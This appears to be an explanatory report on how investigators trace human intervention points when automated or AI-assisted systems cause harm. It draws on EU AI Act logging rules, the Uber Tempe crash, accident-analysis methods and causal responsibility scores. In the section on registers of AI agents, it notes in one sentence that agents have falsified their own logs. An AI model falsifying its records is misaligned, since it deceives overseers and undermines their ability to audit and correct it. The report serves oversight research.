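Car regulators have dealt with a narrower version of this problem. UN Regulation 157, which came into force in 2021, covers automated lane keeping systems. These steer, brake and accelerate for the driver on suitable roads, but may signal her to take over. The regulation requires each such car to carry a data storage system for automated driving, which records whether the driver or the system was in control.

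The recorder must log each time the system switches on or off, and it must distinguish a driver who pressed the off switch from one who took over by steering, braking or accelerating. It must also log each request for the driver to take over and the reason for it, such as a planned motorway exit, a system failure or a driver who seems unavailable. It must log emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and the start of a "minimum risk manoeuvre", the car's attempt to bring itself to a safe stop. Each entry has a date and a time accurate to within one second, and an investigator must be able to tell which software version was running. The data must survive a serious crash and remain readable if the car loses power.

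Because the takeover request has its own entry, the record can show that a driver did not respond. Suppose the recorder has a takeover request at 14.03.10, the start of a minimum risk manoeuvre at 14.03.20, and nothing in between. The driver did not take over in the ten seconds after the request. (Except in severe failures, the car must wait at least that long before it starts the manoeuvre.) If there is a steering override at 14.03.16 instead, she took over after six seconds. In the Air France crash, the certification rules had no category for a failure in the handover itself, but this recorder at least gives the times of the request and of what followed it.

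The record still doesn't explain why the driver failed to respond. When it lists "driver unavailable" as the reason for a request, the car has inferred this from signs such as blinking, head movements and use of the controls. The required entries don't show whether she noticed the warning or understood the traffic around her, and an accuracy of one second is coarse when the time to act was very short. The design also suits a driver better than a caseworker, who has more ways to intervene and may use some of them outside the software. Even so, a hospital could copy the principle by logging the alert, its delivery, its opening, any cancellation and any later recalculation as separate events, which would show whether a doctor's cancellation had lasted.

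### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act has logging duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for benefits. The duties do not apply yet. Three provisions matter most:

- **Article 12** requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use.
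- **Article 19** requires providers to keep these automatically generated logs, to the extent that they control them, for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months.
- **Article 26(6)** places the same duty on deployers for logs under their control, again for at least six months.

Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change the retention periods in Articles 19 and 26(6).

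For most high-risk systems, none of these provisions expressly requires a record of who reviewed an output, what the person saw, how long she took, or whether she agreed. Article 14 requires providers to design a system so that an overseer can disregard, override or reverse its output, but the Act has no matching duty to log these actions. A regulator could perhaps argue that overrides are events relevant to monitoring. Even then, the logs might not include a caseworker's override, because she may have entered it in the office's own case system rather than in the AI system that produced the recommendation.

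Remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in camera footage, is an exception. There, Article 12 requires the logs to include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The Act generally requires two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it. An investigator would therefore know whom to interview, but not what the verifiers looked at.

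The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for this kind of inquiry. One woman's appeal took only eleven weeks, but a court case or an ombudsman's inquiry could easily start after six months, when the log of her case might lawfully have been deleted. Providers must keep a high-risk system's technical documentation, which includes an assessment of the human oversight it needs, for ten years after they put it on the market. An investigator could therefore find a full account of how the provider intended people to oversee the software but very little about what happened to her.

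Solozobov suggests that his six-part record could help turn Article 12's general wording into specific fields. He is less hopeful about AI agents, because there may be no single log of the whole decision.

### What public documents show about AI agents

An AI agent's actions can leave more detailed traces than a caseworker's. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) gives a sample log from an agent that writes emails to customers. Once a draft existed, a setting required approval from the person who had started the task. The log shows the draft's completion, a language model's judgement that the condition for asking a human had been met, the request, the wait, and the person's reply, which was to change the date of an event. An investigator could establish from this that a checkpoint existed and that someone used it to change the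 output. If the person had simply approved the draft, the sample entries would not have shown whether she had read it. The paper presents the example as an illustration of its framework and does not evaluate it in use.

Shi and DiFranzo examined how well public documents describe such controls. They analysed 63 documents about systems that act on a user's behalf: 46 research papers and 17 others, including technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They coded each control as clearly present, partial, unclear, absent or not applicable:

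| Control or record | Absent | Unclear | Partial | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent acts through | 0 | 8 | 15 | 40 |
| Monitoring or traces | 0 | 3 | 23 | 37 |
| Checkpoint placement | 4 | 12 | 40 | 6 |
| Independence of the checker | 2 | 20 | 36 | 4 |
| Recovery or rollback | 2 | 20 | 38 | 2 |
| Contestability | 3 | 31 | 28 | 1 |

The middle rows add up to 62 because each of those controls did not apply to one document. Shi and DiFranzo applied the "clear" rating strictly. A document that mentioned a human in the loop counted as partial unless it also specified when the person came in and for which actions. Retrying a failed task did not count as recovery, because a retry does nothing about an email the agent has already sent. Contestability meant that someone could challenge an action and have it reviewed. The only clear case came from general research on designing contestable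 AI and did not describe a working agent.

These figures describe what a reader can reconstruct from the documents, and the systems may have controls that nobody published. A complaints procedure, for example, would usually be outside the scope of a research paper on how well an agent edits code. Shi and DiFranzo chose the documents for their detail, not their representativeness, and one person did the coding without an independent check. The pattern did hold in both groups, with clear checkpoint placement in 5 of the 46 research papers and 1 of the other 17 documents. An investigator can probably learn what an agent could do from published material, but she will need evidence from the deployer to establish who could have stopped it.

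A detailed trace may also omit the most important fact. Shi and DiFranzo describe a flight-booking agent whose log may record the instruction to buy a ticket but not whether the traveller first saw the final fare and cancellation terms. They propose tracking each consequential action through seven stages (permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation) under a single identifier. A passenger who never used the agent could then cite that identifier when complaining about a cancelled booking.

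### When the evidence crosses company boundaries

Singh and colleagues observed in 2018 that people usually lose track of data once it leaves an organisation. Solozobov argues that this becomes a structural break when AI agents delegate to one another. In the systems he describes, one agent divides a goal into subtasks and passes them to other agents, which may delegate again and call outside tools. The final result comes from a branching set of smaller decisions, so there is no single event to record.

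Each agent then keeps its own log, often in a different format and with no shared identifier. The logs record effects, such as a payment or a changed file, but the instructions and context that would explain why an agent had permission to act may vanish when the task ends. Solozobov proposes that each agent pass on an identifier linking its work to the original task, along with a structured record of its mandate and the limits it checked. This works only if every agent in the chain cooperates. A company that sends a subtask to another company's model through a commercial interface cannot force the supplier to reveal how the model reached its answer.

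Solozobov rates how many of his record's six parts each kind of system can fill without extra instruments. Systems built on fixed rules can fill five, those that combine rules with machine learning three, machine learning with a human reviewer one, and multi-agent systems none. These are his own judgements about types of system, not measurements of real ones. Surprisingly, machine learning with a human reviewer scores lower than the mixed systems, which may not require any review. This is partly because the scoring gives credit for the structured reasons that rules generate automatically, but treats a reviewer's discretionary override as only partly documented.

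He concludes that without shared records, assigning responsibility among the agents is structurally impossible. That seems too strong when the question is where a person could have intervened. The first company can log what it sent across the interface, what came back, which permissions it granted, and whether its own system waited for approval before acting on the answer. Those logs could reveal a missing checkpoint even if the investigator doesn't know how the supplier's model works. To find out whether someone at the supplier could also have stopped the harm, the investigator needs the supplier's cooperation or a court order.

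Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* that existing records are too coarse and come too late. Components may each pass a safety review and still break a rule in combination, and a log read afterwards cannot prevent this. They therefore want systems to produce provenance continuously, so that people can interrupt an agent before the damage becomes irreversible. A deployer that did this would change the chain it was recording, because each warning would add a point where someone could intervene. An investigator could later ask who received each warning.

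### Recording challenges

A provenance record tracks what happened to the data, but it may omit a manager's decision to ignore a warning. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a record of the human decision. It would name who provided evidence, who objected in advance, and who made the decision. It would also include the objections, whether the decision could still be halted or reversed, and its outcome. They write mainly about companies that build the most advanced AI systems, but they also want deployers such as banks and hospitals to record who acted on a model's output, who could have overruled it, and the outcome.

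In the housing case, such a record might show that a caseworker warned against dropping the phone call because wages often arrive late, and that the manager went ahead without answering her. The investigator would then know that the manager had the information in time to use it. Without the record, the office could plausibly claim that nobody had foreseen the problem.

The timing of the entry matters as much as its content. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that an organisation may log a genuine objection only after it has acted. The record then shows that someone listened to the objection, but not that it came in time to affect the decision. They want staff to make the record before the decision takes effect, and to note whether the decision-maker accepted, overrode or ignored each challenge. The public summary would omit challengers' names so that junior staff could object without facing repercussions.

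Nobody seems to have tested the proposal, and it has weak points. People who expect an investigator to read their words may write defensively or move the real discussion elsewhere. The entry on whether a decision could still be stopped is also only a claim by the people who made the decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues partly address this by asking for a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or an admission that nobody has. The named decision-maker must also be senior enough to be fairly held responsible for the decision. If the welfare office entered the caseworker's name on every file, the record would reinforce the crumple zone.

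They also add a register of AI agents, in which each agent has a named owner, a one-line statement of its purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and a date on which it stops unless someone renews it. A separate system should log what each agent does, since agents have falsified their own logs. The expiry date deals with agents that keep running after the person who set them up has moved on. Each renewal date would also give someone a chance to intervene, and the register would show who renewed the agent and when.

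## How do investigators map the chain?

After collecting the records, an investigator has to arrange them to show where people could have acted. Accident investigators mainly do this in three ways. They put events in chronological order, or they sort causes by level, from government down to equipment, in a diagram called an AcciMap, or they use CAST, which involves drawing who was supposed to control what and looking for where control failed. The 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, looks quite different depending on the method used.

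### A timeline of the Tempe crash

At 9.58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 was on its second lap of a test route. An experimental system fitted by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was doing all the driving, while an operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue where there was no crosswalk. Neither the system nor the operator braked for her before the car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

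The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated the crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) draws on the driving system's log and on video from a camera facing the operator. On a single clock, the last six seconds look like this:

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
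|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet (107 m) ahead and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Lidar, a laser sensor, labels her "other" and "vehicle" by turns | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Lidar labels her a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Label returns to "other"; she is partly in the car's lane, and the system plans to steer around her | Looking down |
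| 1.2 | Label returns to "bicycle"; steering around her is no longer possible, and the system suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1.0 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages because the operator has taken the wheel | Starts to steer left |

She first braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

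An investigator can use a timeline to check what people say. The operator told the NTSB that just before the crash she was attending to the tablet on which operators reported unusual events. The tablet's log showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes, and a streaming service's records showed that her account had streamed a television show throughout the trip.

A timeline can also show when it became too late to act. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and from then on Herzberg was where an attentive driver would normally look. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and respond. Full braking would have stopped the car in 2.1 seconds, so the last moment to start braking was about two seconds before impact. The operator looked up roughly a second later. Even these physical facts leave some room for argument, because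 the police reconstruction and the NTSB's report differ on sight distance, as Green points out in *Death By Uber Part 2*.

But the timeline covers only six seconds, and the operator is the only person in it who could have stopped the car. It shows the effect of the decision to suppress braking, but not the decision itself. An investigator could extend the timeline back by several months, but some of what mattered was a standing condition with no date, such as Uber's lack of a dedicated safety manager.

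Chain-of-events models in general miss such conditions, according to slides published by SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation. By strict chain logic, smoking would not count as a cause of lung cancer, because some people with lung cancer never smoked. A missing safety manager is a similar kind of cause, because it makes accidents more likely without being the step before any one of them.

### AcciMap: sorting causes by level

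AcciMap grew out of Jens Rasmussen's layered view of accidents. The investigator draws horizontal levels, places each decision, event or condition on one, and draws arrows from it to whatever it helped cause. She then works upwards, asking what made each entry possible.

Stanton and Salmon, in *Actor Map and AcciMap*, applied the method to the Tempe crash. They first drew an "Actor Map" of the people and organisations that could have created the conditions for the collision, and then an AcciMap of what those actors decided and did. Their aim was to move attention away from the driver and the pedestrian. The NTSB's findings are enough to sketch a simple version:

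- **Federal government:** The road safety regulator asked developers to assess their own safety, but they could decline, and it did not evaluate the reports it received.
- **State government:** Arizona let companies test automated cars without applying for permission or explaining how they would manage the risks.
- **Company management:** Uber had no safety division. The head of operations doubled as safety manager without experience in safety management.
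- **Operations:** Each car carried one operator, and supervisors rarely watched the video of her at work.
- **Events on the road:** The operator looked at her phone, the system changed its label for Herzberg again and again, and nobody braked.
- **Equipment and surroundings:** The Volvo's own emergency brakes were off. A brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a footpath, though signs told people not to cross there.

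An investigator who looked only at the car could easily leave out the last entry. The NTSB could not establish how Herzberg had reached the central reservation, so the bricks may have been irrelevant, but the city replaced them with rocks after the crash.

Arizona's place on the map is more important. Eight days after the crash, the governor ordered the suspension of Uber's permission to test, so the state could clearly stop the tests. But it had never asked companies for a safety plan, so it had no routine way to learn that operators worked alone. In terms of the six questions, Arizona had an available action and the authority to take it but lacked the information. The NTSB recommended that the state require companies to submit an application with a plan for dealing with inattentive operators.

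An AcciMap is good for finding people like these, who were far from the event. But an arrow from "no safety division" to "supervisors rarely watched the video" shows only that the first contributed to the second. It doesn't show how much, or what anyone involved knew at the time.

### CAST: asking why control failed

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, built the CAST method on her accident model, STAMP. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, explain that STAMP treats safety as a property of a whole system and that it depends on how the system's people, technology and surroundings interact. In this model, an accident is a failure of control and can happen even if no part breaks. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides, *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, list traps that the method should help people avoid, including "root cause seduction", the comforting belief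 that an accident has a single cause. People who believe this usually settle on an operator's error or a technical fault, fix it, and then have the same accident again.

In this method, a controller is a person, an organisation or an algorithm that can control something. It sends control actions to the level below and receives feedback from it. It decides what to do using a process model, which is its representation of the thing it controls. If the process model is wrong, a controller can act correctly according to that model and still cause harm.

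The NTSB's report does not use CAST, but its findings supply most of what the four steps need.

The analyst begins by defining the loss and the safety constraint that failed. The loss here was Herzberg's life. The constraint might be that the car and its operator must together detect anyone on the road and slow down in time, whether or not there is a crosswalk. If the analyst instead writes "the operator must watch the road", she has largely assumed from the start that the failure was the operator's.

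Next the analyst draws the control structure. Arizona controlled Uber's access to the roads, and Uber's managers controlled the engineers, supervisors and operators. The operator oversaw the driving system, which drove the car. The analyst then asks what feedback went up each link. Arizona received no safety plan. The supervisors had video but seldom looked at it. When the driving system began to suppress braking, it didn't alert the operator, so she had to notice the danger through the windscreen.

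The third step is to take each controller in turn and ask what it knew and why its action made sense to it. The answers for the Tempe crash are less damning than the bare facts suggest:

- **The engineers who set the braking rules** were worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake violently for nothing. They had the system wait one second whenever it would need to brake harder than about 0.7 g, so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. If hard braking could still prevent a crash after that second, the system braked. If it could only make the crash less severe, the system sounded an alert and slowed down gradually. The NTSB accepted that a brief pause might be technically reasonable, but objected to combining it with a refusal to brake hard in an unavoidable crash.
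- **The people who switched off the Volvo's emergency brakes** had a technical reason too. The car's radars and Uber's used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for which system to obey if both gave a command.
- **The managers who removed the second operator** had introduced a tablet that made it easier to record unusual events. They thought one person could now do both jobs, and that would let Uber put more cars on the road.
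- **The operator** had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. Nobody had ever reprimanded her, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in late 2017.

None of this excuses the operator. Uber had taught her that phones were banned, and she spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down. The NTSB regarded her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the poor monitoring that tends to develop when an automated system rarely fails. A CAST analyst would add that her job had given her little feedback that looking away was dangerous. If Uber replaced her with someone more careful, that person would get just as little feedback.

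The driving system was also a controller, and its process model was wrong. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing where there was no crosswalk.

In the last step, the analyst looks for causes that run across the whole structure. The most striking one in Tempe is that several groups relied on the same person. The engineers could tolerate weak predictions and suppressed braking because an operator was there to take over. Uber increased that dependence by switching off the car's factory automatic braking and removing the operator's colleague. Each decision was easier to defend on its own than together with the others, and Uber had no dedicated safety manager to assess their combined risk.

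An analyst can find two further causes only by comparing different parts of the company. Uber trained its operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, and even used motorised dummies to practise, but this knowledge did not shape the design of its software, which made almost no allowance for them. Supervisors usually checked video only after a report that someone might have broken a rule. Uber encouraged operators to report one another, but once each operator worked alone, nobody else was in the car to see her phone. Removing the second operator therefore probably weakened the supervisors' checks as well, and the NTSB agreed that it made the poor oversight worse.

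### Six places where someone could have acted

The investigator can now put the design and management decisions next to the operator's last seconds:

| Point in the chain | Who could act | What they knew | How long they had | When the capacity was lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software design | Uber's engineers | Uber's own training covered people crossing away from crosswalks | Throughout development; the fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times | When Uber put this version on the road |
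| Suppressed braking | The engineers who set the emergency rules | False alarms were a risk, and the operator was the main safeguard | Throughout development | In the design; it took effect 1.2 seconds before impact |
| Factory brake system | Uber, with Volvo's help | The two systems conflicted | From the decision to switch the brakes off until the crash | Each time the driving system came on, the last time 19 minutes before the crash |
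| Second operator | Uber's managers | One person would now do both jobs | About five months in which to reverse the decision | September to October 2017 |
| Monitoring of operators | Supervisors | In under a year, checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule; nobody had reported this one | Almost five months after she moved to working alone | Never fully: the cameras kept recording, but supervisors rarely watched |
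| Last seconds | The operator | She had trained for such hazards but did not see Herzberg, and the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact | Two to four seconds if attentive, about one second after she looked up | About two seconds before impact |

The alert was only a nominal intervention point, since nobody can stop a car in a fifth of a second. The effective intervention point came earlier, when an attentive operator could have seen Herzberg and had just enough time to brake. The operator had the authority and training to do so, and the brakes would have worked. Because she missed that chance, it would be wrong to describe her simply as a moral crumple zone.

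At the other five points, people had much longer to act and were under far less pressure. Uber's changes after the crash are good evidence that they could have acted. By the time it resumed testing nine months later, Uber had changed the frequency of its own radars and agreed with Volvo which system would have priority, so the factory brakes could stay on. It had put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. It had also stopped suppressing braking, although it was testing at no more than 25 miles an hour, where false alarms may be less of a problem.

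These changes were possible, but that doesn't prove any of them would have saved Herzberg. Volvo simulated the crash with its own automatic braking switched on, assuming the sensors worked ideally. In 17 of 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, the car missed her, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 miles an hour.

The NTSB traced all this and still named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak supervision. The agency does not assign blame, but a reader who sees only the first sentence of its finding could easily think it did. A CAST analyst would have used much the same evidence without putting one cause first.

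### PHASE: control diagrams for AI systems

CAST has a counterpart called STPA, which engineers use to find hazards before an accident. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon adapted STPA to AI as PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). They released an early version in 2024 and have since revised it. Although they designed PHASE for prevention, an investigator can follow its diagrams backwards from a harm.

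Rismani and colleagues found that an AI system's place in the diagram can depend on how an organisation uses it, whereas a conventional diagram gives each part a fixed place. This change in who counts as the controller is their most useful one for mapping the chain. One of their cases was software that warns doctors of blood infections in premature babies. If doctors may ignore the warning, the software only gives them feedback. If the hospital requires them to follow it, the software controls the doctors, even if the hospital still calls it decision support.

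The housing case comes close to this. The caseworker formally controlled the recommendation, but if rejecting it took a supervisor's signature and approving it took one click, the software arguably constrained her more than she constrained it. An investigator who drew the diagram from the office's manual would put the caseworker above the software, but one who drew it from daily practice might well put the software above the caseworker.

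An analyst using PHASE also draws the system's boundaries around the processes of building and using it, rather than around the model, because developers control the data and the design but not exactly what the model learns. The analyst also looks for harms that arise when an AI system changes after release, through retraining, updates or new uses, while its safeguards stay the same. An investigator therefore needs to draw the control structure as it was on the day of the harm, which may differ from the one the organisation originally approved.

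Suppose the infection warning contributes to a wrong diagnosis. Rismani and colleagues describe how an analyst could trace the problem to three places. The data team may have left out something about the hospital's patients because nobody on the model team told them it mattered, which is a missing feedback link. The model may have been poorly trained. Or the doctor may have misunderstood what the alarm meant, which is a wrong process model. These causes could also combine. For example, a gap in the data might have done no harm if the doctor had understood the system's limits. Checking only the model's accuracy would not reveal such a combination.

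The evidence for PHASE is still thin. Rismani and colleagues tried it on three systems: the infection warning, an insulin pump that adjusts its own doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. None was an AI agent, and each time the researchers were trying to anticipate harm, not explain an accident. The lead author carried out the analyses, and colleagues and subject experts checked them. The researchers also acknowledge that arrows for control and feedback poorly represent people who decide things together or influence one another informally. In a welfare office, for example, a new caseworker may approve files quickly because everyone around her does, even though no one shown in the diagram told her to.

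### TRACE: changing one premise

TRACE is much smaller in scope. *When "No Worries" Went Wrong* (Khalastchi, 2026), an October preprint, develops it from three years of work on social robots. A host asked one of these robots, Alice, to let him know when a visitor arrived. The visitor came, the two men started talking, and about ninety seconds later Alice drove up and told the host that his visitor was there. Every component had worked, but the system had no record of why the host wanted to know, or step for checking whether the message still mattered.

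The name stands for trigger, rationale, assumptions, constraints and effects, the five things the reviewer records about an action. She then changes one premise, keeps the original request the same, and follows the change through the system with five questions:

1. Under a stated policy, should the effect change?
2. Did the system establish the new fact, and if not, did it have a means of doing so that it left unused?
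3. Did the fact and the purpose of the action reach the point of decision in time?
4. Could that point stop, delay or reorder the effect?
5. Would the repair cause the opposite mistake?

The reviewer looks for the earliest break she can demonstrate. If she can't determine where it occurred, she writes "unknown". If the policy is unclear, she asks for a clearer one rather than calling the behaviour a defect, since the host might have wanted a formal announcement anyway.

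Khalastchi also tried the method on a robot from someone else's published study. The robot sets out to remind a person to take medication, but a closed door forces it to take another route. The reviewer then changes a premise by supposing that the person takes the medication during the delay. Under a policy that requires a fresh check before a late reminder, the robot should ask whether the reminder is still needed. The public code included an action for asking questions, but the published plan did not use it, so the chain breaks at its second question. The robot would then deliver an unnecessary reminder and record a success, so an investigator who searched the logs for errors would find none.

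The same procedure works on the Tempe crash. Investigators change the premise that the operator is watching the road. If the policy is that the car may drive itself only while someone supervises it, the car should warn her or slow down when she looks away. The inward-facing camera recorded where she was looking, but nothing in the car used the recording during the drive. This chain also breaks at the second question, and Uber repaired that break with the camera it installed after the crash. The fifth question is also useful, because operators could get annoyed by a camera that sounds too often and start ignoring it.

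TRACE has had even less testing than PHASE. Khalastchi reports four examples, three of them from his own project, and says they are not a benchmark for detecting defects. He wrote the policies in the visitor and medication cases for the review, and they did not govern the real robots. The result also depends heavily on which premise the reviewer thinks of changing.

### What each method finds and misses

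| Method | What the investigator draws | What it is good at finding | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Events on one clock | When a chance closed; statements that the records contradict | Standing conditions, and the reasons for decisions |
| AcciMap | Decisions and conditions on levels, with arrows between them | People far from the event, such as regulators | What each person knew, and how strong each influence was |
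| CAST | Controllers, their actions and their feedback | Missing feedback, and safeguards that all rely on one person | Exact timing and informal influence |
| PHASE | The same, with data, models and changing roles | Software that has come to control its reviewer; changes after release | Joint decisions and social pressure |
| TRACE | One changed premise and its path to an effect | The first step at which new information stopped mattering | Staffing, budgets and anything else off the path |

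*Models and methods for collision analysis* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, RAC Foundation, 2019) applied eight accident methods to this crash and judged them against systemic, theoretical, methodological and practical criteria. It recommended using AcciMap together with the Actor Map. The comparison rested on expert judgement, so it doesn't show that investigators who use AcciMap find more causes or prevent more crashes than those who use other methods. The recommendation was also made for road collisions, and an investigator of an AI-assisted decision may care more about what each reviewer could see and do, which CAST covers better.

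The methods work well together because they answer different questions. It makes sense to begin with the timeline, since the later steps depend on its facts, and then draw the control structure. TRACE is most useful after that, for examining a particular step that looks suspicious. A full control analysis takes time and expertise that an ombudsman with hundreds of complaints about the same software may not have. She needs a separate timeline for each person's file, but one control diagram can cover everyone whose case the office handled in that period, because the quota, the screen and the rule about signatures were the same for all of them.

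## Would an intervention have changed the outcome?

Mapping the chain shows who could have acted, but not whether acting would have helped. Volvo tested this for one safeguard by simulating the Tempe crash with its own automatic braking system switched on. Investigators of a welfare office's decision have no such simulator, so they have to work out which steps in the chain depended on which others.

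### The but-for test

Lawyers usually start with the "but-for" test, under which an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The office would not have stopped the woman's payments that morning if the caseworker had not clicked, so the click was a cause. The software would not have put her over the limit without the rule that counted wages by payment date, so the rule was a cause too. The test allows any number of causes, which suits an investigator who wants to look beyond the last person who acted.

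The but-for test gives the wrong answer when two safeguards fail together. Suppose the office had sent every file to two reviewers, a recommendation went through unless both objected, and both approved the woman's file. If either reviewer had objected, the other's approval would still have let the recommendation through, so by the but-for test neither approval caused the payments to stop. Each reviewer can truthfully tell the investigator that an objection from her alone would have made no difference, yet the payments stopped because both approved.

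Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, illustrate the problem with an election that one candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. Changing any single vote would not have changed the result, so no vote passes the test. They also use an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's throw was just as accurate and would have broken the bottle anyway, so the test fails to count Suzy's throw as a cause.

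An office could create Suzy's situation with a default setting that makes the software stop a benefit at midnight whenever nobody has reviewed the file. The caseworker's click would still be what stopped the woman's benefit, even though she would have lost it that day without the click.

### Actual causation

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of "actual causation" that deals with both problems. An analyst first builds a structural causal model, which lists the variables (the things that could have been different) and gives an equation for working out each one from the others. The two-reviewer office needs three variables: each reviewer's answer, and whether the payments stop. Under the equation for the payments, they stop unless both reviewers object.

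Roughly, an event is a cause if the outcome depends on it under some contingency, that is, after the analyst changes certain other things in the model. In the election, she can suppose that five other voters had switched sides. The count is then 6 to 5, and each remaining vote for the winner is decisive. In the office, she can suppose that the second reviewer had objected. The first reviewer's approval then decides whether the payments stop, so it was a cause. By the same reasoning, the second reviewer's approval was also a cause.

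With that much freedom, an analyst could count almost anything as a cause, so the definition adds a restriction. The outcome must still follow from the event when the analyst resets any of the steps in between to what actually happened. If she supposes that Suzy didn't throw, Billy's throw seems to decide whether the bottle breaks. But his rock never actually hit the bottle, and when she restores that fact, the bottle survives even though he threw, so his throw was not a cause. The same restriction rules out the office's midnight default, which never stopped anything.

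Lawyers have their own test for such cases, Richard Wright's NESS test, under which an event is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares the two approaches and reviews a refined definition that accounts for which events are normal. People tend to see a departure from normal practice as the cause, such as a manager's decision to drop a phone call that caseworkers had always made.

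### A score for each reviewer

Actual causation is all or nothing, so it treats a voter in an 11–0 election like a voter in a 6–5 one. Chockler and Halpern add a degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this event. An event that was not a cause scores 0. For two reviewers who both approved a wrong recommendation, the score depends on the office's rule:

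| Rule | If only one reviewer had objected | Other changes needed (*k*) | Each reviewer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either reviewer can veto | The payments continue | 0 | 1 |
| Both must object | The payments still stop | 1 | 1/2 |

The scores need not add up to 1. Two reviewers who each have a veto both score 1, and neither one's veto lowers the other's score. When all the reviewers have approved, however many there are, each scores 1 divided by the number of objections needed to block the decision. Similarly, the winner of the election would have lost only if six people had switched, so each voter scores 1/6. If one of the two reviewers had objected under the stricter rule, she would score 0 and her colleague, whose approval would then be decisive, would score 1.

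Chockler and Halpern point out that engineers can use low scores as a sign of fault tolerance, because a low score means that no single component is critical. When the outcome is a harm, low scores for every reviewer are a bad sign, because they mean that no reviewer could have prevented the harm alone. An office that requires two objections to block a decision therefore has weaker protection than one with a single reviewer who can veto, even though it carries out twice as many reviews.

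The score counts how many things would have had to change and ignores how hard each change was. In the hospital example, the software would have reversed the doctor's cancellation after fifteen minutes, so the hourly checks would have continued only if he had cancelled the change and the software had not reversed his cancellation. A simple model gives him a score of 1/2 for this, even though he was resuscitating someone else and the alert contained almost no useful information. An investigator therefore needs to ask the six questions as well.

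The score also depends on the choice of model. Suzy scores 1/2 in a simple model of the broken bottle. She scores 1 in a more detailed model that records whose rock hit the bottle, unless the analyst rules out the odd scenario in which Billy throws accurately and still misses. Two competent analysts could easily disagree in this way about a welfare office.

Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame to account for what people knew. It is a person's average degree of responsibility across the situations she thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely she thought each was. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows whose. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

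Suppose the housing caseworker could have stopped the payments by herself, and had reason to believe that one recommendation in fifty was wrong. Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, her degree of blame for wrongly stopping a benefit is then 1/50. If the payroll entries had been on her screen, someone could argue that she should have known this recommendation was wrong, which would put her degree of blame close to 1. Chockler and Halpern expect lawyers to argue over which state of knowledge to use, and note that different legal theories have used what the person knew, should have known or knew afterwards. Their definitions don't settle moral blame, because they leave out the person's intentions and alternatives.

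### Causal models of joint decisions

Researchers have also built models larger than the one with two reviewers, in which a person and an AI system make many decisions together. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round, an AI recommends one of eight treatments, and a clinician accepts it or overrides it with another. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives for twenty rounds or leaves hospital earlier.

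In one failed case, the clinician followed the AI's recommendation at step 10 and put the patient on a ventilator. To estimate the effect of an override, the researchers used the events of the case to infer the chance factors behind it, such as how this patient tended to respond. They then replaced only that action and ran the model forward with the same chance factors, so the result applies to that patient rather than being an average across patients. If the clinician had given vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, instead of ventilation, the treatment would have had an 82% likelihood of success.

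An override at step 10 also changes what the AI and the clinician do afterwards. Triantafyllou and colleagues attribute 54.4% of the override's effect to the patient's condition and 45.6% to their later choices, mostly the AI's. They suggest that a clinician who could not have predicted the AI's responses might carry 73.5% of the blame for her action.

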